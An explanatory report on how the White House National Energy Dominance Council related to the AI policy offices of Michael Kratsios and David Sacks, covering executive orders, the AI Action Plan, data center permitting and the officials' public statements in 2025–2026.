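# The National Energy Dominance Council and White House AI policy under Michael Kratsios and David Sacks

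## What were the three offices, and how were they formally linked?

President Donald Trump created the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House advisory body on energy, by executive order on February 14, 2025. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum chairs it, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright is vice chair. They ran energy policy, while Michael Kratsios and David Sacks ran policy on artificial intelligence. Kratsios directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's in-house science and technology staff. Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, usually shortened to "AI czar", until March 2026.

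Companies train and run AI models in data centers, buildings full of computers that draw power around the clock. The largest new ones need as much electricity as a city, so the power grid became a limit on how fast the AI industry could grow. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, held a symposium for the council's first anniversary, *The State of American Energy Dominance* (2026). Burgum said there that five technology companies alone planned about $400 billion of capital spending for 2026, and that the need for power was driving it.

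The energy officials and the AI officials had documented formal links and shared talking points, but it is harder to establish how much they dealt with each other. Burgum and Wright each run a department, so what they did for data centers as secretaries was not necessarily the council's work.

The three offices had very different legal foundations. Congress created OSTP in 1976, and the Senate confirmed Kratsios as its director in March 2025. The council rests on a presidential order, which a later president could revoke. The *National Energy Dominance Council Act of 2025* (Carter, 2025) proposed to write it into statute. Sacks's post had the weakest legal basis. *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'* (McKenzie, 2024) reported when Trump picked him that it was an advisory position that needed no Senate confirmation. All three offices could advise and coordinate, but they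 needed a department or regulator to permit a power line or keep an old plant running.

### Executive Order 14213

The White House's *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council*, the text of Executive Order 14213, mentions AI once. In the opening section, Trump listed the aim to "lead the world in artificial intelligence" among the reasons for producing more energy, alongside reviving manufacturing and restoring "peace through strength". The order does not mention data centers, even in its request for a review of energy markets, which was to cover power for "American homes, cars, and factories". In February 2025, AI was therefore one of several justifications for a policy mostly about oil, gas, minerals and permits.

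The next sections set up the council inside the Executive Office of the President and fill its seats. Besides the chair and vice chair there are 17 named members:

- eight heads of departments or agencies: State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Agriculture, Commerce, Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency
- the budget director and the US Trade Representative
- the deputy chief of staff for policy and the president's assistants for economic policy, national security and domestic policy
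- the chairs of the Council on Environmental Quality and the Council of Economic Advisers, and the director of OSTP

So Kratsios had a seat by virtue of his office. Sacks did not, and timing cannot explain the omission, because Trump had announced the AI czar's post ten weeks before signing the order. Trump kept the right to add members, but only "the heads of such other executive departments and agencies", and Sacks headed neither. Adding him would have required an amendment or a broad reading of that clause.

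There is no good sign that Trump ever did it. *One Year In* (May 2026), a short profile of the council by the Washington lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, still puts the number of core officials at 19, as in the original order. That is weak evidence, since the firm may have just counted the names in the order.

From May 2025, Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and national security adviser. Both posts had seats on the energy council, so its 19 seats belonged to at most 18 people. Rubio also signed the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025, with Kratsios and Sacks. Rubio and Kratsios sat on the energy council, but Sacks, whose job was solely AI and cryptocurrency, did not.

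The council's functions are all advisory. It advises the president on how to use presidential authority to produce more energy, and on how to improve every stage of the energy process, from permitting to export. It helps the government and private energy companies work together. It must also recommend to the president a National Energy Dominance Strategy with long-range goals, and advise on keeping energy production policies consistent with it.

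On top of these standing duties Trump set six tasks for the first 100 days, which ran out on May 25, 2025. The council was to:

- recommend a plan for raising public awareness of energy
- advise on what each agency could do under its existing powers
- review the most important energy markets
- advise on incentives for private investment
- identify practices that raise energy costs
- consult states, localities, tribes and companies

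The second of these is closest to what AI companies wanted. Trump's examples there included "rapidly and significantly increasing electricity capacity", reopening closed power plants and bringing small modular nuclear reactors into service. He also asked for gas pipelines to New England, California and Alaska.

The reporting line runs to the White House chief of staff's office, which Burgum must also consult when convening meetings. In its advisory work the council must, "when appropriate", coordinate through its chair with three presidential assistants, those for economic policy, domestic policy and national security. The president's science adviser is not one of the three, and neither is the AI czar. This matters more than the seating plan, I mean the membership list, might suggest: 

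Kratsios could speak at a meeting of the full council, but Burgum had no standing duty to bring business to him between meetings. At the FDD event, Burgum said his staff worked regularly with the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. The order also made Burgum a standing member of the National Security Council.

Trump's order gave the council one power over the rest of the government. Agencies must cooperate and supply information when the chair reasonably asks, as far as the law permits. The order does not change any department's legal authority. Interior still issues drilling permits on federal land, and the Energy Department still issues emergency orders to keep coal plants open. The council's executive director, Jarrod Agen, did not always distinguish the council's role from the department's. In CSIS's *The National Energy Dominance Council* (2025), a public conversation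 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he described the emergency power as the Energy Department's and then said "we" had started using it to keep coal plants open.

### Sacks and the 130-day limit

Trump hired Sacks, his AI czar, as a special government employee. People in this category do temporary work for the government and may keep a private job. Federal law limits them to 130 days of service in any 365-day period, about half the working days in a year.

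Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress questioned whether Sacks had kept to half-time. In a letter dated September 17, they asked him for a list of the days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Under federal ethics guidance, a day counts if the employee is paid for it or does more than trivial work. The lawmakers calculated that Sacks would have reached the limit on May 29 if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, and on July 25 if he had worked every business day. Craft Ventures, his investment firm, said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar.

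The Daily Beast reported that the administration read the limit as 130 non-consecutive days. The wording of the law supports that reading, since "consecutive" describes the 365 days and not the 130. But the letter went out on the 167th business day of the administration, so Sacks was within the limit only if he had done no more than trivial government work on at least 37 of those days, and none on weekends. Outsiders had no way to check this, because the job consists largely of calls, meetings and emails.

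The count mattered because his status let Craft Ventures keep paying him while he shaped policy for industries in which he had invested. The White House also gave him ethics waivers. Sacks sold some technology holdings, but he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by The Public's Radio. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers".

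It is less certain where Sacks's post sat. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, placed it inside OSTP. If that is right, Kratsios's seat gave Sacks's office an indirect place on the energy council. But Trump chose Sacks before naming anyone to lead OSTP, and the lawmakers addressed their letter to Sacks at the White House. Even if his post was inside OSTP, Sacks may not have answered to Kratsios. The two men were linked as co-chairs of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts, but this role did not link Sacks to Burgum.

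### A start-up or a black box

Trump announced the energy council in November 2024, and the people setting it up then fought over its leadership, structure and mandate, according to *Trump taps McPherson-Smith as executive director for national energy council* (Bikales, 2025). Its first executive director, Oliver McPherson-Smith, came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and left within weeks. By April 1, Agen was doing the job, though one source was unsure he would stay, according to *Senior Burgum aide joins White House energy council* (Richards and Bravender, 2025). Agen's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Agen, 2026) gives his appointment date as April 7, 2025, after two months as a senior adviser at Interior. He was still in charge in August 2026.

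The energy council's founders had a larger institution in mind than the one Agen ran. *Inside the White House's National Energy Dominance Council* (Cai and Lefebvre, 2025) described the National Security Council and the National Economic Council as its models, and counted power for the AI boom among its goals. At CSIS, Agen called it "a very small team" and "a start up within the White House". He said he had hired people from industry and not "a bunch of academics", and admitted that in the early days nobody in the building knew what the council was.

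Six staff members spoke at the anniversary event in February 2026: Agen; two deputies, Blake Deeley and John Reiten; Peter Lake, senior director for power; Merav Ceren, who handled international energy policy; and Brittany Kelm, an oil and gas specialist who had worked at Shell and Valero. *18 Trump energy, enviro officials to watch in 2026* (Bravender, 2026) also listed Nick Elliot, who had run the Energy Department's grid office. None of their titles includes AI. Lake, a former chair of the Texas utility commission, had the role closest to it. *Power grid guru Peter Lake to leave Trump's Energy Dominance Council* (Siegel and Tamborrino, 2026) called him a key architect of the effort to expand electricity production for AI. He left at the end of July 2026, and the White House had not yet chosen a successor when it confirmed his departure.

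Most of the small team's work happens out of sight, which critics noticed early. Just after the 100 days ended, Anchondo and Stevenson (2025) reported in *'Black box'* that the council appeared to have no website and that the White House would not say who worked there or how often the members met. The headline's phrase came from Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Supporters replied that reports were not what mattered. Jeremy Harrell, who heads the conservative clean energy group ClearPath, expected "direct action" by agencies, and Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation wanted the council to coordinate departments without publishing reports.

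Agen's account at CSIS that September works as a reply to the critics, although he was answering a friendly host. He said companies came to him with projects stuck in permitting, including a paper manufacturer that wanted to generate its own power. The council, he said, sat "at the hub" of the agencies involved and could act as "a connector for people". He believably described a useful job, but one that leaves few public records, which was Pielke's complaint.

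The connections were also selective. *Trump's 'energy dominance' council in search of projects to champion* (Stevenson and Anchondo, 2026) reported that Burgum's list of favored projects included no wind or solar. In August 2026, Kelm left to run the Washington office of Sable Offshore, an oil company whose California pipeline she had helped restart while working at the White House. Ethics experts said in *A White House official helped an oil company advance its projects* (Stevenson, Bikales and Waldman, 2026) that the law should have barred her from any Sable work once she began negotiating for the job. The White House said she had done no "official" work on Sable matters during that time.

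By early 2026, the council had become somewhat less secretive. Reporters could name its staff and question them in public, and the Energy Department had put up a page about it. But in October, Elder (2026) still wrote in *Trump's Energy Council Is a Massive Sham* that the council "operates in secrecy".

The National Energy Dominance Strategy is the best test of that charge, because it is the one substantial document that Trump told the council to produce. The council does not seem to have published it. The Department of Energy's *About NEDC* repeats the duty to recommend a strategy but does not link to one. Tiber Creek Group does not mention it in a list of the council's accomplishments that includes a power-plant agreement with mid-Atlantic governors and a delegation to Japan. Burgum may have given Trump a strategy privately. The order set no deadline and did not require publication.

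## Who was given which job in the AI Action Plan and the data center order?

Trump asked for the AI Action Plan on January 23, 2025, three weeks before he created the energy council. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14179, gave three advisers 180 days to write the plan: his assistant for science and technology, his Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and his national security adviser. Kratsios and Sacks held the first two posts, and Rubio held the third by the time the plan came out.

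The three had to coordinate with the president's assistants for economic and domestic policy, the budget director, and the heads of relevant departments. Kratsios and the national security adviser decided which department heads were relevant, and Sacks had no formal say in that decision.

The plan's three authors were formally equals, but OSTP seems to have done most of the work. According to NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research, OSTP asked the public for ideas on February 6 and received more than 10,000 responses. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing at which Kratsios was the only witness, credits OSTP with leading the plan's development and expects it to oversee implementation. The committee's footnote for that claim cites OSTP's own website, so this is partly the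 office's description of itself.

Other agencies commented on drafts of the plan. Dean Ball, who worked on it at the White House, wrote on launch day in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that their input had "consistently sharpened" the plan. He did not name the agencies. Interior and Energy probably commented on the electricity pages, but it is unclear whether anyone from the energy council's staff took part.

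### The plan's infrastructure actions

The second of the three parts of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) covers infrastructure and opens by claiming that AI is the first digital service to require "vastly greater energy generation" than the country has. A few lines later, it lists the energy council among the steps Trump had already taken to speed up permitting, along with a program to modernize permitting technology and a new office for large investors. None of the recommended actions that follow gives the council a job. The plan mentions the council only once more, in the footnote that cites the order creating it.

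The authors named a lead agency for most of the other infrastructure work, but not for permitting or the grid:

| Subject | Actions | Named leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Permitting and federal land | 7 | None |
| Power grid | 4 | None |
| Chip manufacturing | 2 | Commerce |
| High-security data centers | 2 | Defense, intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and Commerce's standards institute for one; none for the other |
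| Skilled workers | 6 | Labor, Education, Commerce, Energy and the National Science Foundation, in various combinations |
| Cybersecurity of infrastructure | 3 | Homeland Security for two; none for the third |
| Secure AI systems | 2 | Defense for one, the intelligence director's office for the other |
| Response to AI incidents | 3 | Commerce's standards institute for one; Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office for another; none for the third |

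The Energy Department leads only one infrastructure action by itself, research training for students and teachers at its national laboratories. Interior, which manages more land than any other department, is missing from the infrastructure part and appears only in the science chapter, as a possible partner in sequencing the genomes of life on federal lands. OSTP leads no infrastructure actions, although it has several jobs elsewhere in the plan. Sacks's title appears only with his signature.

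The four grid actions would have suited the energy council well: keep existing power plants from closing early, get more out of existing power lines, connect dispatchable power (plants that can run on demand, such as gas or nuclear) more quickly, and write a "strategic blueprint" for energy. Trump had already told the council to recommend a national energy strategy. The AI Action Plan does not explain whether the blueprint was that strategy or a separate document.

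The White House may have had an innocent reason for leaving the grid without a lead. Much of the grid is outside its control because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent regulator that the plan never mentions, oversees wholesale power markets. Officials may also have assumed that Wright would handle power plants, since his department had the emergency powers. Either way, a reader could not tell from the plan whom to hold responsible.

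Trump signed the data center order on July 23, the day the AI Action Plan came out. In it, he assigned five of the plan's seven permitting actions to particular offices, but none of its four grid actions.

### Who does what under the data center order

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14318, divides the work like this:

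- **Commerce** must launch an initiative to support projects financially. This could include loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are advance promises to buy what a project produces. Commerce consults OSTP, and other agencies tell OSTP about any existing money that could help.
- **Interior and Energy** offer sites on federal land. They consult industry first, and consult Commerce on which companies should get the sites. Defense can lease out land on military bases by competition.
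- **The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ)**, the White House office for environmental reviews, coordinates new categorical exclusions. Each exclusion exempts a class of federal action from detailed review because it normally has no significant effect. Agencies had 10 days to send CEQ the existing ones that might be useful.
- **The permitting council**, a separate agency unrelated to the energy council, can put projects into FAST-41, a program that publishes and coordinates permitting timetables.
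- **The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)** changes its rules on air, water, toxic substances and contaminated land to speed up permits. It also looks for polluted sites that data centers could reuse.
- **The Army** had 180 days to review whether data centers need their own nationwide permit for work in wetlands and waterways.

The data center order mentions neither the National Energy Dominance Council nor the AI czar. Kratsios has a small role in it. He is consulted about funding and receives lists of what is available. Burgum and Wright have much more to do, but as department heads rather than as council members.

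The omission of the energy council is odd, because nearly everyone with a job under the order already sat on it. The order has no overall coordinator, and Trump could have added one sentence asking the council to track the work. He may have left the council out because it only advises, while most of the order's tasks need legal authority. This is plausible, though OSTP also only advises, and Trump gave it a role.

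A week after the launch, Kratsios said he would judge progress by the time from a company's first application to approval and "shovels in the ground" (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). OSTP does not issue any of the permits that determine that time. Kratsios also invited audience members who had run into bottlenecks to tell him. Agen later offered companies much the same help on behalf of the energy council. Kratsios did not mention the council, so developers who heard both men might have been unsure which office to contact.

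### A 300-megawatt data center on federal land

Suppose a company wants to build a $9 billion data center on land managed by the Interior Department. The data center will draw 300 megawatts, all of it for training and running AI models.

The company first has to show that this is a Qualifying Project. The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI, and any project that adds more than 100 megawatts of load qualifies, so 300 megawatts meets both thresholds. A project can also qualify if Commerce determines that it has a commitment of at least $500 million, if it serves a national security purpose, or if the secretary of Defense, Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it. These other routes matter more for supporting projects, such as a turbine factory or a gas plant, which may add little load of their own.

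But only load "dedicated" to AI counts. If the company used only 90 of its 300 megawatts for AI and the rest for ordinary cloud storage, the building would not meet the definition of a data center project. On a plain reading, a secretary could not designate it as one either, because designation is open only to projects that already meet one of the order's definitions. Trump did not say who checks the load figure. Interior's staff would probably do it, since an agency has to identify the project to the permitting council. Meeting the definition gives the company access to the order's benefits, but not a permit or a right to sue if an agency is slow.

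The company could ask Commerce for a loan. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major federal actions, and a large federal loan can count as one. Trump told agencies to presume that financial help below 50% of a project's total cost does not give the government substantial control and therefore does not trigger a review. A $3 billion loan would be 33% of the cost and would qualify for the presumption. A $5 billion loan, at 56%, would not, and the lending agency would have to judge how much control it had.

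This presumption helps our company less than it seems to, because the company wants federal land, and permission to use that land is a federal action no matter who pays for the building. The presumption helps developers on private land most. The loan may also be hypothetical, since Commerce does not appear to have launched the financing initiative.

**Land.** Interior's Bureau of Land Management would have to grant a right-of-way, after Interior had consulted Commerce about the company. If the site belonged to Wright's Energy Department, that department would negotiate a lease instead.

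Wright was working on putting data centers on federal land before the AI Action Plan existed. Energy Connects' *US Energy Chief Plans to Use Federal Land to Build Data Centers* reported in April 2025 that he aimed to have them running on the department's land by the end of 2027, and it included a supporting statement from Kratsios. In July the Department of Energy chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Department offices asked for bids at three of them in September, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). On July 20, 2026, the department's nuclear security agency picked a contractor, Amentum, for a one-gigawatt data center at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). The selection only allowed Amentum to start negotiating a lease, and Wright's target date was 17 months away.

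This is also the step where the energy council could help most. The company could take its problem to Agen's team, and then Burgum could ask his own land bureau to hurry, or Wright could do the same at Energy. As chair, Burgum can also ask other agencies for information and cooperation. None of this would appear in the file, and both the approval and any lawsuit would name Interior.

**Environmental review.** Interior decides here as well. CEQ coordinates the exclusions, but in its April 2026 guidance CEQ (2026) told each agency to establish and justify its own, with supporting data on record. An exclusion covers actions that normally have no significant effect, and CEQ reads "normally" as "considerably more often than not". Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026) reported that, in the most extreme cases, an exclusion can cut permitting from several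 years to a few weeks. If no exclusion fits the company's 300-megawatt building and its power supply, Interior has to do a fuller study. The council could press Interior for a quick answer, but Interior would have to defend the decision.

The Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* (2026) announced in June that a developer could build on 88.5 acres of public land in Nevada, and cited the data center order in support. The bureau had studied the site in 2023 for a solar project. The local community of Boulder City and a coalition of environmental groups appealed. On September 1, less than three months after the approval, Interior's own board of administrative judges put it on hold, even though the energy council's chair ran the department. The law firm Beatty & Wozniak (2026) called it the first time the federal government had stopped an approved data center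 project. The stay is temporary, and the developer may still win. Heatmap reported that at least two more data centers on public land, both with their own gas power, were about to enter federal permitting.

**The timetable.** Once Interior identifies the project, the permitting council's executive director has 30 days to list it as a "transparency project". *President Trump Targets Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Deployment in Recent Executive Actions* (2025), an analysis by the environmental consultancy ESA, explains that such a project gets a public schedule but nobody is accountable for keeping to it. The stronger status is "covered project", under which agencies commit to a timetable and answer for delays. The permitting council decides which projects get this status, but it does not decide whether to grant the permits.

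The lighter status was first used in 2025, for mining projects, according to the Permitting Council's *Year One Trump Administration FAST-41 Accomplishments* (2026). The first data center to become a covered project was a QTS expansion in Richmond, Virginia, on April 2, 2026, more than eight months after Trump signed the order. The Permitting Council (2026) put the start of construction as late as January 2028. A far larger project followed in June. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes a 10-gigawatt complex in Ohio, partly on a former Energy Department uranium site, with Commerce and Energy as partners of the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Army Corps of Engineers leads the federal permitting for both projects. The announcements do not mention the energy council, but this is weak evidence that it was not involved, since press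 releases would not normally mention informal help.

**Wildlife, water and air.** Interior and Commerce share the duty to check for harm to endangered species. Trump told agencies to do a single review covering common construction work over the next 10 years, so that a company would not have to wait for a separate study of every routine task. If the site touches protected wetlands, the Army Corps decides on the permit. EPA writes the rules for air pollution from any gas turbines on the site, but a state agency usually issues the permit. Burgum has direct influence over the species review, but on the wetlands and air permits the energy council could only call a meeting and make requests.

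After these steps, the company still needs electricity. The order speeds up federal permits for power lines and power plants, but it does not put anyone in charge of connecting the data center to the grid. The company has to arrange power through a utility and usually a regional grid operator, or build its own plant.

### The coal order named all three

Three months before the data center order, Trump ordered a report on coal power for AI data centers. In the White House's *Reinvigorating America's Beautiful Clean Coal Industry and Amending Executive Order 14241* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14261 of April 8, he told the secretaries of the Interior, Commerce and Energy to identify regions where coal-powered infrastructure could support the data centers, and to assess the market, legal and technological potential for expanding that infrastructure. They had 60 days, until June 7, to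 send a consolidated report to the chair of the energy council, to Kratsios as assistant for science and technology, and to Sacks as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

The report is a clear formal link between the energy council's leadership and both AI officials, but a weak one, because Trump did not tell its three recipients to meet, reply or act on it. Burgum had to help write the report as Interior Secretary and then receive it as the council's chair.

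The same order gave Burgum two other jobs as chair. He had to designate coal as a "mineral", which entitled it to the benefits of an earlier order on mineral production, and Wright had to send the president a plan for coal technology through him. The designation changed how agencies were to treat coal, so it went beyond advice. Trump gave Burgum no such tasks as chair when he dealt with data centers in July.

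It is unclear whether the three secretaries delivered their report. They do not seem to have published it, but Trump had not asked them to, and a report to three White House officials could easily stay private. The main news in the Department of Energy's account of its work on coal, *The Trump Administration Is Reaffirming Coal's Role In American Energy Dominance* (2026), was that Wright had revived the National Coal Council, an advisory body. The revived council first met on January 15, 2026.

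## What did the energy and AI officials say and do together around the launch?

In 2025, energy and AI officials both told the public that the United States had to beat China in AI and needed far more electricity to do so. Both groups attended two of the same events in July. There is much less evidence that they worked together. They mostly spoke in separate sessions, and when they named the colleagues they dealt with, they didn't mention each other. The best clue to closer contact is a three-part description of the power grid that appears in the AI Action Plan and, six weeks later, in a talk by Agen.

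### Power, China and the race

At his Senate confirmation hearing on January 16, 2025, Burgum warned that the US could lose the AI race without more always-on electricity and called renewable power "unreliable", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Needs More Electricity to Win AI Race, Says Trump Energy Czar* (2025).

Sacks said something similar later that month, after investors panicked over the release of a more efficient AI model by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. He told a television interviewer that having "the biggest data centers" was still an advantage, and that he would work with Trump to make them easier to power. Plautz (2025), in *Energy is AI's barrier to entry. David Sacks knows it*, reported the remark and added that nobody knew how much influence Sacks would have over energy policy. The White House did not answer questions about his role.

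Burgum repeatedly spoke of an "AI arms race". He used the phrase in late April at the Hill & Valley Forum, a gathering of technologists and policymakers, where he said that not losing the race was on the energy council's agenda. He also said that "China is winning on electricity", as The Washington Times (2025) reported, and changed Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "build, baby, build", since "we got to build AI data centers". He spoke of an arms race again in Washington in July and in Milan in September, where he called winning it one of the principles of US energy policy at a joint briefing with Wright, according to Energy Connects' *United States wants to win the AI race with affordable, reliable energy* (2025).

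Kratsios and Sacks usually just said "race". On July 23, Sacks called the consequences of losing it "unthinkable", and Kratsios told reporters that winning was "non-negotiable", as Fox News reported. Burgum's hearing came about two weeks before Sacks's interview, but that does not show that Sacks took the idea from him, because American politicians had talked about an AI race with China for years.

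The officials differed more on what the country was short of. Wright focused on power plants. He said on July 23 that the US had to add more than 100 gigawatts within five to seven years, and that owners planned to close 100 gigawatts by 2030. (By Burgum's estimate, one gigawatt powers Denver.) Wright wanted to "stop subtracting" capacity before trying to add it. Burgum also worried about the supply of gas turbines. Sacks was less specific, telling reporters that he wanted the US to lead in data centers "and in the energy that powers those data centers".

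At the end of Kratsios's CSIS interview on July 30, the interviewer, Gregory Allen, brought up adding tens or even hundreds of gigawatts to the grid and asked how Kratsios would know whether the country was moving fast enough. Kratsios cited permitting times and categorical exclusions but gave no target for power. He said the head of a company building Stargate, a huge data center project in Texas, could not find enough electricians and was flying them in from more than 40 states. Allen suggested that permits and electricians were the bottlenecks Kratsios was most focused on, and Kratsios agreed.

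Kratsios did not describe how OSTP worked with the energy council. He named the Labor and Education departments and the National Science Foundation as partners in training workers. The Energy Department came up only because its experts could test AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Agen made similar omissions at CSIS on September 4. He said that Burgum and Wright were "very involved" in AI and in finding enough energy for it. He said his team worked on energy exports with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the US Trade Representative, and that Burgum, Wright and EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin were "talking all the time". He did not mention Kratsios, Sacks, OSTP or the AI Action Plan, which seems notable because he brought up the AI race himself several times.

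He also said that AI would be a topic on Burgum's trip to the United Arab Emirates that November, and that companies wanted to partner with the US on AI at home and abroad. Selling American AI abroad was one of the three main parts of Kratsios's plan, so the two offices had a reason to talk.

Richard Goldberg, the energy council's senior counselor until August 2025, advised on "AI energy infrastructure" among other subjects, according to his biography in FDD's *Powering U.S. Energy Dominance with Secretary of the Interior Doug Burgum* (2025). The council's own work therefore included AI, but this isn't evidence of contact with the AI officials.

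### Pittsburgh and Washington

Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, organized the first of the July events, the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit, held on July 15 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His office's announcement, *Senator Dave McCormick to Host Inaugural Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit* (2025), described it as a chance to show how the state could power AI.

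Bloomberg Government's *Trump Hails $92 Billion in Investments for AI, Energy Projects* (2025) reported that Trump used the summit to promote more than $92 billion that companies were to invest in data centers, power plants and grid upgrades. Blackstone, an investment firm, pledged $25 billion of it during the morning's first panel, according to The Allegheny Front.

Sacks was due to speak on that panel about how to win the AI race. Washington Examiner's *Dina Powell McCormick will kick off energy summit with a bang* (2025) lists the other speakers as Blackstone's president and the heads of Arm, a chip designer, and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. Burgum and Wright also came to Pittsburgh, according to Washington Examiner's *America's 'destiny' is to dominate every industry, Trump says* (2025), but neither was listed for that panel.

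Kratsios may also have attended the summit. The index to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at the Inaugural Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania* (2025) lists him with Burgum, Wright and Sacks, but it also lists Xi Jinping, so being listed does not show that someone attended.

All four men took part in the launch of the AI Action Plan on July 23 at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. The Hill and Valley Forum and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, hosted the event. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025) records Trump thanking Sacks for organizing it. On stage, the podcast's hosts gave much of the credit to the teams of co-host David Friedberg and the forum's Jacob Helberg, which had put the event together in a couple of weeks.

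Sacks and Kratsios presented the plan together near the start. According to the machine transcript in Speak's *Winning the AI Race*, Kratsios said OSTP had gone to all the agencies whose work touched AI. Like Dean Ball, he did not say what the energy officials had contributed. News reports credited other people with the plan. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, said Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, had produced it. Lai (2025), in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development*, added Kratsios and said the three had spent months gathering detailed input from AI companies and other industry leaders.

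Burgum and Wright had their own session later in the day, between Bessent's and Lutnick's. Friedberg introduced them as chair and vice chair of the energy council and asked what it was doing for AI, so they were speaking for the council as well as their departments. Burgum told the audience that anyone who needed power for an "AI factory" and had not yet talked to the council should "come and talk to us". He said his staff were mapping supply chain shortages and pressing turbine makers to produce more. Wright said his department's offer of 16 sites for data centers had drawn 300 responses.

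Neither man mentioned Sacks or Kratsios in the session, according to Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 4*. Wright referred to meetings that morning, after which he thought the country needed more than 100 new gigawatts. The machine transcript is too rough to show who held them. They could have included the AI officials, but Wright may have meant only meetings with companies, since many technology executives were in town.

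Trump spoke at 5:21 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025). He thanked Burgum for producing cheap energy and recalled his surprise at how much electricity the AI companies said they needed: "Double what we produce right now for everything, right?" He then signed the data center order, along with orders on exporting American AI and keeping political bias out of the models the government buys.

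The podcast was the most regular meeting place for the two sides. Friedberg interviewed Burgum for it at a gas export terminal that spring (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), and Wright appeared at the podcast's annual summit later in 2025. The energy officials were therefore reaching Sacks's audience and sharing a platform with his friends. They probably talked business with him around these events, but the events themselves are not evidence that they did.

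### Stabilize, optimize, grow

Agen told his CSIS audience that "we kind of have a three-phase approach" to the grid, and connected it at once to winning the AI race. The AI Action Plan already had the same three steps, in the passage on a "strategic blueprint" for energy, which the American Public Power Association reproduced for its members:

| | AI Action Plan, July 23 | Agen, September 4 |
|---|---|---|
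| Stabilize | "stabilizing the grid of today" | "stabilizing the grid" |
| Optimize | "optimizing existing grid resources" | "optimize the grid" |
| Grow | "growing the grid for the future" | "the last phase of that is to grow" |

The same three verbs in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence, even though anyone planning a power grid might decide to keep what exists, use it better and then build more. Agen may have taken them from the published plan. The energy council's staff may have supplied them for the plan before it was published, or the wording in both places may have come from the Energy Department. I think the first explanation is the most likely because it is the simplest and requires no contact. Agen's "we" slightly favors the second.

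The match would be stronger if he had kept using the phrase. Broadband Breakfast's *Top White House Energy Official Details Plans to Accelerate Nuclear, Grid* (2025) seems to show him using it again on October 15, but the article is probably a late report of the September conversation, since the interviewer and the remarks are the same.

**Stabilize** means keeping existing plants running. By July 23 the Energy Department had used its emergency powers under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep open two plants that were about to close. Agen's example was a coal plant in Michigan. He said the Midwest had come close to a blackout that summer and the plant had prevented it, though he gave no figures. The AI Action Plan also proposed using backup power sources when demand peaks, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, but Agen did not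 mention this.

**Optimize** means getting more electricity through existing lines and substations. The plan suggested better grid management software and upgrades to power lines. Agen spoke of replacing old equipment with more efficient equipment. His interviewer, Joseph Majkut, who directs CSIS's energy program, asked if he meant upgrading substations and "reconductoring", which is hanging higher-capacity wires along an existing route. Agen said yes, and that his team was working on it.

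**Grow** means building new supply. The plan called for advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion, and for changes to power markets to reward reliable plants. Agen, by contrast, talked almost entirely about nuclear. He wanted reactors, data centers and the grid planned together, with the military as an early customer. Start-ups would build their first reactors on military bases, and the Energy Department would supply used fuel that still had energy in it.

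This phase relied on four executive orders on nuclear power that Trump had signed in May 2025. The administration's targets included having 10 large reactors under construction by 2030. Trump also directed Wright to set up a pilot program and get at least three advanced reactors started by July 4, 2026, as Trump recalled a year later in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Announces Plans to Expand US Nuclear Power Capacity* (2026). Wright repeated the promise at the July launch. Trump assigned the pilot program to Wright as Energy Secretary, so it is not evidence that the council and the AI officials worked together.

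Nuclear power would also come late. Wright expected the industry to need government help for about another ten years, and Burgum said nuclear power was "not the thing we need in the next twenty four months". Both expected natural gas to supply the power in the meantime, and Agen agreed. But gas plants need turbines, and one of the podcast's hosts complained to Burgum and Wright that he was struggling to get them for a one-gigawatt data center in Arizona.

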